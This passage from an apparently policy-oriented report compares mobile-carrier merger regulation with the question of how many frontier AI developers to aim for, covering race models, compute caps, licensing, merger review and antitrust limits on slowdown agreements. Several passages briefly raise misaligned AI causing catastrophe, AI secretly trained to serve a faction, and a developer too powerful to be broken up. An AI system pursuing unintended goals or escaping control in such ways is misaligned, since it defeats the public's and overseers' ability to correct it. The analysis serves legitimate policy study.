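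The consultants work for Compass Lexecon, which advises companies on mergers, and several of the favourable studies they cite have closer ties to the industry. The GSMA produced the 2017 study of Austria and commissioned the one by Frontier Economics. The consultants' criticisms of the regulators' studies are often good, and this section has relied on them, but they don't examine all the studies equally closely. They list four faults in RTR's price study, while their only comment on the GSMA's Austrian study is that one effect took two years to become significant. They don't mention the missing data, which Ofcom had pointed out three years earlier.

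BEREC published the final version of its own review in October 2026. It found no clear evidence that greater scale alone leads to more investment, innovation or competitiveness, and said prices rose in the short and medium term after the mergers it examined, even where authorities had imposed conditions (TeleSemana's *BEREC sitúa a la Unión Europea entre los mercados con banda ancha* (2026)). Telecompaper's *Berec report finds EU telco consolidation unlikely to boost investment* reports that BEREC does not think EU rules are holding back domestic or cross-border mergers.

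BEREC also has an interest in this, since its members enforce the rules that the carriers want to loosen. Its review drew on existing public sources, with the evidence on prices coming mainly from BEREC's own 2018 study and the Lear study for the Commission, so it adds an official judgement but no new measurement.

Some of its arguments about scale also concern mergers between carriers in different countries. In the draft, BEREC noted that Vodafone had sold its businesses in Hungary, Spain and Italy, and that Telefónica was leaving much of Latin America. It quoted an article by T. Shortall, who could find no case of a Europe-wide company buying a country's third or fourth carrier and using its scale to improve that carrier's position. This is good evidence about owning networks in many countries, but very weak evidence about merging two in the same country.

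The draft's financial figures are more relevant to the carriers' claim that they can't afford to invest. European carriers spent 19.6 per cent of their revenue on investment in 2023, against 18.3 per cent in the United States and Canada. Fourteen large European groups earned an average return of about 11 per cent on their capital in 2024, while regulators put the cost of capital for older fixed networks at about 6 per cent. Both comparisons make Europe look somewhat better than it is. Americans pay more for service, so a similar share of revenue buys more network per person, and the fourteen groups include Deutsche Telekom, which owns most of T-Mobile US. Still, companies earning these returns don't obviously lack the money to invest.

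### Findings that survive a change of method

The best-supported price effect is that light and medium users in Austria paid more for about two years. RTR and BEREC found this by comparing countries, and both AFCA's simulation and the studies that separate voice from data are consistent with it. However, the effect disappeared in some of BEREC's own checks. The Irish and German price effects change with the method, the basket or the source of the data.

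Neither Ofcom nor the Lear study found that a merger or a smaller number of carriers reliably raised total national investment. The merged company's network usually gets faster, though, as can be seen in Austria, Ireland, Italy and the United States without complex statistics. The improvement can take up to five years, whereas any price increases tend to come in the first two or three. This difference in timing helps explain why regulators who study the early years find harm and consultants who study the later ones find benefits.

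Another limit of all these studies is that they cover only mergers that authorities allowed, which were mostly the less worrying ones or came with conditions. Better methods can't fix this, because nobody can measure what would have happened if Three had bought O2 in Britain or if AT&T had bought T-Mobile. If the authorities were at all good at identifying harmful deals, the mergers they blocked would have raised prices by more than the ones studied.

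## Deciding how many frontier AI developers to aim for

Regulators who chose a number of carriers mainly weighed lower bills against duplicated masts and the risk of less investment. If they chose badly, customers paid a few euros a month too much or put up with a slower network for some years. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, also have high fixed costs and customers who want lower prices, but most of the argument about how many there should be concerns other issues.

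Frontier AI companies may race, cutting safety work to stay ahead of each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A failed phone network mostly hurts its own customers, but an accident with a very capable model could harm people who have never used it, so its developer has too little reason to prevent the harm. Whoever controls the best models might also gain a kind of political power that no phone company has had. Fewer developers would probably reduce racing but concentrate power, so a number that suits one concern may be wrong for the other.

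### Early race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

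Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, it would have won only one time in n, so the second effect weakens as n grows. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), if that is below 1. With e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five.

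Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge would usually reduce the danger. The exception is when each team knows its own skill but not the others'. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, a μ high enough to make skill much more important than cutting corners, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

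Teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't react to each other, but people in the laboratory do react. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind also encouraged it.

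Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what a third would change. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks. But if close rivals push each other to take risks, the gap between developers may matter as well as their number. A merger of the second and third companies could leave the leader with a closer competitor. The British authority counted that as a benefit when it approved the merger of Vodafone and Three, but a closer competitor might make an AI race worse.

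A merger also combines resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. In the model, splitting a fixed total of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt it even if it didn't race.

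Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so they can afford both safety and new capabilities. The limit would be a maximum, like the FCC's two cellular licences of the 1980s. The advice holds only if the firms spend enough of the extra money on safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, and whether it also raises the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

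### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much danger each additional developer would add. Its model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and each developer chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the period.

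More capability research shortens the takeoff period but leaves less time to build up the safety knowledge that makes later models less dangerous. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a large commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds against that rival by 2.5.

The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three developers race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes both figures and sets the advantage of arriving early so that three developers would choose this pace. Gan then uses the model to calculate the pace that would be best for the three jointly if a common rule bound them all. At that pace, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would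 fall to 6 per cent.

The difference comes from what a developer gains by waiting. If one of the three delays by a month at the racing pace, everyone is more likely to survive, which raises the expected value of its stake by about 2.75 per cent. But it loses 0.25 per cent because its earnings arrive later and 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize get worse, so it has no reason to slow down. If all three delay together, the safety gain is three times as large, and each loses only the 0.25 per cent because nobody's odds change. A developer that speeds up takes much of its expected gain from its rivals, just as the fourth carrier in the earlier worked example took most of its customers from the other three.

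Adding a developer makes each one less willing to wait, mainly because its own delay removes a smaller part of the total danger.

| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with arriving early half as important | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
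| Three, under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, under a common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also tries assuming that each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. Research shares then peak with three developers, and by the model's formula, each of five developers would do only as much research as each of two. With five sources of danger instead of two, the total danger would be two and a half times as large. Under this assumption too, the chance of catastrophe rises with every added developer, from one to five.

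The direction of these results is more believable than their sizes. With four developers in the model, capability research uses all the compute that safety doesn't, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need revenue, but the model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff period. It also gives each developer its own compute, so going from three developers to two removes a company and all its computers. A real merger would put both companies' computers under one owner, which could speed up the merged company.

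The case for slowing down also depends on safety knowledge growing during the extra time. Without that growth, neither racing developers nor whoever set a common rule would choose a slower pace, because a longer takeoff would only add months of exposure to dangerous models. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule would cut it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain.

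Even taken at face value, the table only weakly supports aiming for two developers. Halving the importance of early arrival reduces the danger slightly more than removing a developer does. A single developer would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger of its own research, so in this model it would choose the same pace as three developers under a common rule. The rule would therefore bring the same safety benefit without creating a monopoly, but it would have to bind every developer. If only one of the three slowed to the common pace, the others would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent.

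### When two rivals hold back

Developers in Gan's model choose their pace only once, so they can't threaten to speed up if a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

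Whether they race depends on the hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing would be. Suppose the safety threshold rises at half a firm's maximum speed. Each step forward raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. The formulas then give three ranges:

- Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms can't keep holding back, because either would do better by racing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, each races if it expects the other to race regardless, but they can also hold back together, and both prefer that outcome.
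- Above 1, they can still hold back together, but racing regardless no longer makes sense for either firm.

Every case has two firms, so the number of firms alone doesn't determine what happens. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain. But the hazard in this calculation includes only the firms' own lost profits, so they might race at a level of danger that the public, which has more to lose, would find unacceptable.

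Restraint is also harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track companies' unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, that disaster was least likely when teams knew nothing about anyone's abilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams could respond to what they learned only by choosing a different level of safety at the start. Real developers can also respond later, so the newer result is probably the better guide.

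The two firms can sustain restraint if each holds back but threatens to race once the other stops holding back. Carriers could use the same kind of threat to keep prices high, and three could do so more easily than four, which was a reason to want four. If a small group of AI developers could hold back together more easily than a large one, that would be a reason to want fewer. This is an extrapolation, since Fudenberg and Koh don't model a third firm. Developers that learned to coordinate their pace might also start coordinating prices.

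Having only one developer would not guarantee caution either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a monopolist releases a risky system at the right time only if the ratio of harm to others to its own liability equals the ratio of customers' gains to its profit. If a monopolist would pay for a tenth of any harm, others would bear nine times as much as it does. If its customers gain only twice as much as it earns, it would release systems too early. With two firms, either may release too early to gain customers, or wait too long in the hope of learning from its rival's mistakes.

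### The case for several developers

The usual arguments for competition still apply. An article from the Civitas Institute, an American think tank, warns that a few powerful developers could charge more for worse products. It adds that a small industry can more easily capture its regulators, so that officials protect the companies they are supposed to supervise. Both concerns are familiar from telecoms, although the evidence on mobile prices was stronger for some customers and periods than for others.

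Concentrated power is a more serious concern if AI becomes as capable as the race models assume. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares company projects with national and allied ones. It argues that a national project could help a government undermine democracy, and that other countries might respond by racing. If there were several developers, an official or executive who wanted to misuse the most capable models would at least face others with similar models and a reason to object.

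Several developers can also try different approaches to safety, and customers can switch to another if one system fails. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on balancing power in the age of AI, warns that too much centralisation creates "brittle single points of failure", though it accepts that some central oversight makes the system more stable.

How much this helps depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each developer's safety method has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If three developers use unrelated methods, the chance that all three have one is only 0.1 per cent, so a hospital that relies on AI will almost certainly be able to find a working alternative during an outage. But the chance that at least one has a flaw is 27 per cent, and that is the figure that matters for a catastrophe any one developer could cause.

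If all three copy the same method, both figures are 10 per cent, and the hospital's extra suppliers give it no protection. Choi and colleagues point out that most modern systems already build on similar foundations. Counting developers can therefore overstate the number of independent approaches, much as counting carriers that share a radio network overstates the number of networks. Choi and colleagues also find that similarity makes racing more likely. If one company's system turns out to be safe, its rival's probably will too, so each has more to gain by reaching customers first.

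### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, weighs these considerations in the most extreme case, where Western countries combine all their AGI development into one project. It concludes that one project is "probably net bad", but that the answer is very uncertain. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and last updated it in March 2025.

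A single project would end racing between Western companies, but the benefit might be modest. Governments could regulate the race instead, and competition sometimes improves safety because it gives companies a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. Combining all the West's compute might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might combine its own projects in response, and a government that had created a single project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target.

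Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have less reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply, and it would probably work very closely with the American government. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if somebody had secretly trained its AI to serve a particular person or faction. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. Rules could require the project to share its models and accept outside checks, but a project with that much power might be able to ignore them, and rules are easier to remove than competitors.

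High costs alone don't make a monopoly inevitable, though someone who believed they did might prefer to plan for a single developer. Forethought argues that if revenue is more than twice the cost of training a model, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. With revenue of $250 billion and training costs of $100 billion per developer, each would receive $125 billion. This is a little too simple, because competition would also lower prices and so reduce the total revenue to be shared.

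How many developers to aim for depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of one from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, at below 10 per cent. Gan's main case uses 75 per cent for developers racing at full speed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Gan's applies only if such a race happens, but somebody who believed the higher one could reasonably accept much more concentration of power to avoid a catastrophe.

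### Evidence on the number itself

Nobody has tested any of these models against a real change in the number of frontier developers. Gan calibrated one to a scenario, while the others derive their results from assumptions about how firms behave. Economists could compare mobile prices across 33 countries because each country had its own carriers. The leading AI developers sell to much of the world, so economists can't compare countries with different numbers of them. A national regulator also couldn't set the total, because if the United States reduced its developers from five to three, China's would remain.

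A surplus mobile carrier was fairly easy to correct. With AI, having too many developers or too few may be hard to undo. A merger can remove an extra developer, but it can't undo a catastrophe that developer has already caused. If there is only one developer and it has become more powerful than its government, it may not let anyone break it up.

We therefore have no good basis yet for aiming at two, three or five developers. The case against having only one looks stronger than the case for any particular larger number, because a common limit on the pace of development could in principle provide the main safety benefit of a monopoly while preserving competition. If governments can't enforce such a limit, the argument for fewer developers becomes much harder to dismiss.

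## Applying caps, reserved access and merger review to AI developers

A carrier can't bypass a spectrum regulator, because the government decides who may transmit. Governments don't have this control over AI developers, who can get the chips, electricity, data and skilled staff needed to train a frontier model from private sellers. Compute is the closest counterpart to spectrum, since every developer needs it and officials can count chips more easily than they can measure talent.

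Some people have already proposed ideas for AI that resemble the mobile tools, though mostly with other aims. The right-hand column of the table contains inferences from mobile policy, not proposals by the people named.

| Mobile tool | What people have proposed or done for AI | Inference from mobile policy |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum cap | The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 a worldwide ceiling on the compute for any one training run | Limit each company's share of all compute |
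| Limited number of licences | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in 2023 that an agency license powerful models; Dziuda later suggested limiting the number of competitors | Issue a fixed number of licences to train frontier models |
| Set-aside | Several governments give researchers or local companies cheap compute | Reserve enough compute to support a new frontier developer |
| Merger review | Authorities have examined partnerships and hiring deals for harm to competition | Approve a merger because it would reduce racing |

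### Spectrum and compute compared

The state controls spectrum and can cap how much each carrier holds as a condition of licensing it, whereas private companies own most compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A compute cap would limit what companies may buy from each other, so it would need a new law, and it might force some of them to sell machines they had bought legally.

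The supply of spectrum also changes slowly. The amount the FCC counts toward its limits rose from 180 MHz in 1994 to 1,123 MHz in 2026, about sixfold in 32 years. Global compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that rate it would grow sixfold in less than two years.

This makes foreclosure harder. To keep a rival short of compute, an established developer would have to outbid it for new chips every year, and at the current rate each year's new chips add more capacity than the world had at the start of the year. Compute can still be scarce for a while. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) suggests that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If developers are racing, a year's shortage could put one of them out of contention.

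No American or EU law requires a licence to train a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their most powerful general-purpose models and to manage the risks those models pose, and China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public. Neither system limits how many companies may take part.

Regulators can find an illegal transmitter by picking up its signal. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute, at 86 sites. A government that could demand records would account for more, but it would still have trouble telling what the chips were doing, because a building that trains new models looks much like one that answers customers' questions. The common rule in Gan's race model limits the share of compute that goes to capability research,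 so inspectors would need access to the companies' internal operations to enforce it.

National borders matter less for AI than for mobile service. A customer in Lyon needs a network in France but can use a model that runs in Texas. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). American rules would therefore reach most of the industry, but companies could respond by building elsewhere. A cap set at a quarter of American compute would let a company hold about 18 per cent of the world's total, plus whatever it built abroad. Chips also cross borders illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

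### Caps on compute

Limiting each company to a quarter of all compute would guarantee at least four holders but would allow forty. A share cap therefore suits people who want more developers or fear that one will dominate, but it wouldn't help people who want fewer.

A cap set in absolute units would quickly go out of date. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and no company may hold more than 25. If the total grows 2.5-fold in a year, those 25 units become 10 per cent of it, and the minimum number of holders rises from four to ten. After a second year of the same growth, the minimum would be 25 holders.

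Real growth is about that fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A cap would apply to the total stock, for which the increase depends on what the regulator measures:

| What the cap counts | Growth in a year | Share that a 25 per cent cap becomes | Minimum number of holders |
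|---|---|---|---|
| The round figure above | 2.5-fold | 10% | 10 |
| Raw computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 9.6% | 11 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 5.4% | 19 |

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Newer chips run them much better than their raw speed suggests, which is why the last figure is so high.

These minimums hold only if somebody buys all the compute. Spectrum exists whether or not anyone uses it, but manufacturers make only as many chips as they can sell. If only four companies wanted that much compute and each had reached its 25 units, the total would stay at about 100. The cap would have stopped the industry from growing without adding any developers. People who want slower progress might welcome that, but a regulator who wanted more competition would not have achieved it.

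A fixed cap on chips would become looser over time, because the same chips could do more. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another matched it for four hundredths of a cent. A fixed stock of chips is clearly becoming more capable, but these figures overstate how quickly, because some of the fall probably comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They also cover the cost of running models, not of training them.

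Yudkowsky proposed lowering his ceiling on training runs as methods improved. A regulator would thus need to keep raising an absolute cap to protect the same number of holders but keep lowering it to hold back capabilities, so a single cap can't do both.

A share cap avoids the first problem but requires a rule on whose compute counts. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs from cloud companies, so the same chips could count towards the owner's total or the developer's. The FCC's old 20 per cent ownership test would have added OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's, because Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. It would not have added Anthropic's to Google's, because Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in early 2025, even though Google also supplied Anthropic with compute. If the cap is meant to protect the number of developers, it makes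 more sense to count chips by user than by owner. Cloud companies would then have to report their largest customers.

A screen would work better than a cap when measurements are rough, but it protects competitors only as much as the regulator chooses, as AT&T's purchase of spectrum from EchoStar showed.

### A limited number of licences

People who want fewer developers would need something like the FCC's two cellular licences of 1983. Most licensing proposals don't limit the number of licences. When Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, he wanted it to enforce safety standards that any number of companies could try to meet. Expensive standards might deter some companies, but the government would not set the number.

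Suppose a government issued three licences to train frontier models. An auction would award them to the companies that expected the largest profits from restricted competition, and those companies might not be the safest. In a beauty contest, officials would have to judge safety promises that are hard to check. The government would also need to be willing to revoke a licence, but revoking one would remove a third of the licensed developers and cut off that company's customers. The threat of revocation would therefore be weak, as it is for new carriers that miss build-out deadlines.

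The licence would also need a definition of a frontier model, and any fixed definition would soon cover ordinary ones. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a system at today's frontier will cost 1/169 as much to run in two years. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches a given level, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Definitions based on training compute have the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Grok 4, the largest run in the same Epoch AI summary, took about 50 times as many.

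A government could keep raising the threshold, which would let anyone build what had been a frontier model a year or two earlier. Or it could keep the threshold fixed and try to enforce it against a growing number of small companies. The FCC did not face this choice in 1983, because a third company in Chicago could not have built even a poor cellular network without a licence.

Permissive merger rules could also reduce the number of developers without a licensing system. But companies would decide which mergers to propose, so the two most careful developers might combine and leave the least careful one unchanged.

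### Public compute as reserved access

A spectrum set-aside costs a government some auction revenue, but the government already controls the spectrum. It usually has to buy or rent compute before it can reserve any.

Most public computing programmes serve researchers. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives academics time on computers from public agencies and companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a research supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, in 2025. Two other programmes look more like set-asides because they favour a possible competitor. In December 2024 Canada promised up to C$240 million towards compute for Cohere, a Toronto developer. In 2025 India chose the startup Sarvam to build a national language model and offered it 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months.

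These amounts are small by frontier standards. Global AI compute had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s around the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, so Sarvam's allocation was about 0.03 per cent of the total. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, Canada's whole contribution to Cohere would have covered about a day and a half of Anthropic's spending.

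Britain reserved a quarter of its two-way 3G spectrum for a newcomer. A government that wanted to give a new AI developer even a twentieth of the world's compute at the start of 2026 would have needed a data centre the size of the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI puts that site at roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents and $35 billion. If global capacity then grew 2.6-fold within a year, the same site would provide less than 2 per cent of the total. A carrier's reserved spectrum, by contrast, stays the same fraction of its band for decades. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for a handful of sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That could support useful European models, but keeping a developer at the frontier for long would take much more money.

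The mobile record suggests that any larger programme should require recipients to have enough money to pay their staff and electricity bills for years, since the carriers that lasted had rich parent companies or other businesses. It should also limit subletting, because demand for compute is so strong that a struggling newcomer could easily rent its cheap chips to an established developer, much as several small carriers sold their reserved spectrum.

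Companies can also build products on another company's model, as virtual operators do with a carrier's network. This gives customers more products to choose from, but it is a poor way to become a frontier developer, because leading developers' terms generally forbid using a model's output to build a competing model.

### Partnerships, hiring deals and mergers

Competition authorities have spent much of their effort on AI deciding whether a deal counts as a merger at all. Large technology companies have invested in developers without buying them, or hired a developer's staff and licensed its technology while leaving the company in existence. The British authority, the CMA, has ruled on the most cases:

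| Deal | Date of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Not a merger; the investment was too small to give Microsoft influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but approved |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the rules; British sales and market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger; Google had not gained enough influence |
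| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not a new merger; Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

Inflection is the most useful precedent. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and paid for a licence to its models. The CMA decided that a team and its know-how could count as a business, so a company can't always avoid review by hiring people instead of buying shares. It approved the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor in chatbots and models. Germany's authority also thought the deal was a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. Seven EU countries asked the European Commission to review the deal, but withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in another case that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that lacked the power to review a deal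 themselves.

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, published a study of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with AI developers. It described how the developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, and how the investors could gain influence and sensitive information. The FTC did not try to undo the partnerships. Hiring deals have since become larger. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion to license technology from the AI chip designer Groq and hire its leaders.

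Most full mergers involving AI developers have been with other kinds of company. For example, SpaceX's acquisition of xAI in February 2026 did not change the number of frontier developers. Authorities do not appear to have ruled on a merger between two leading developers, so it is unclear how they would treat one.

The EU's December 2026 guidelines should help with smaller deals. EUbusiness reports that they cover, for the first time, "killer acquisitions", meaning purchases of young companies that might have become rivals. They also contain an "Innovation Shield" for harmless deals involving research projects and startups. Neither provision changes which deals the Commission can review.

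### Safety in merger law

A merger that reduced racing between AI developers might save lives and still break competition law. The test under the Clayton Act is a merger's effect on competition, and in 1963 the US Supreme Court refused to excuse an anticompetitive bank merger because of its overall benefit to society. The merging companies could argue that safety is part of a product's quality, since customers such as hospitals and banks may prefer a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But this argument covers only benefits to customers, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

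Evidence would be another problem. Under the CK Telecoms judgment, companies in the EU must prove any benefits they claim. A developer could cite Gan's finding that two racing developers are less dangerous than three, but an official could object that the finding depends on an assumed level of danger and doesn't model a real merger.

The FCC could weigh a wider range of public benefits in mobile mergers because it had to approve the transfer of licences. No agency has an equivalent role for AI, and creating one would require new legislation, whether the aim was to stop AI mergers or to permit them.

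Some governments can overrule their competition authorities. In 2008 Britain added financial stability to the grounds on which ministers may decide merger cases, and then let Lloyds TSB buy the failing bank HBOS despite the competition authority's concerns. AI safety could in principle become another ground. The precedent is discouraging, since Lloyds needed a government rescue within months, partly because of HBOS's losses. In the EU, national governments can block or restrict a merger to protect interests such as public security, and the new guidelines explain when they may do so. They can't use this power to allow a merger that the Commission has prohibited.

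### Replacing a merged developer

An authority might approve a merger of two developers on the condition that they help set up another developer. DISH shows how hard this is, even when the replacement already owns spectrum and gets nine million customers. Building its network cost more than $13 billion, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in four months.

Transferring assets to a newcomer would be easier than in telecoms, because a merging developer could hand over a complete copy of a model and still keep its own, whereas a carrier that gives up spectrum can no longer use it. But the copy would age quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap is similar in other areas, the newcomer would have to improve its copy within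 about half a year, or the copy would be little better than a free model. Regulators can't order the people who could make those improvements to go and work for the newcomer.

The newcomer might have a stronger incentive to use its chips than DISH had to use its spectrum. DISH's spectrum gained value while unused, but chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a developer that left them idle would lose money.

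The targets would be harder to write for AI developers than for mobile carriers. Suppose the newcomer promised to match today's best models within three years. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, it could meet that target at about 1/2,200 of today's running cost and still be far behind its rivals. The authority could instead require it to stay within six months of the leaders, but that would force it to race them. A remedy that makes a newcomer compete as hard as possible is usually a good one for mobile carriers, but for AI it could add to the danger that had made people want fewer developers.

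### Agreements to slow down

Developers that want to go slower could agree to do so without merging. American law treats such an agreement more harshly than a merger, although the agreement is easier to reverse and leaves every company in existence. Separate developers that agree on a pace may break the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. If they merged lawfully, the combined company could set any pace, because a single company's decision isn't an agreement between companies.

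American courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it. They condemn others, such as plain agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, without weighing these effects. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in 1978, when engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings. An agreement can also be illegal without mentioning prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition in cleaning diesel exhaust.

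The issue became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. Anthropic was already carrying out one part of his plan alone, but the rest needed coordination among companies and governments (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within days OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

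On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the developers in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they also cite a July statement in which senior AI staff asked the government to support a global slowdown. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

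The AI subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, which a 2007 Supreme Court case, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, makes difficult. Telephone subscribers had accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, and the court held that similar behaviour was not enough, since each company might have had its own reasons. The AI subscribers have somewhat more evidence, because the leaders of four rivals endorsed slower progress on the same day. But they did so by praising an essay, which falls well short of agreeing on a pace, and the subscribers would also need to show that a slowdown harmed them.

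Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Most of the other proposals would protect less than a slowdown requires:

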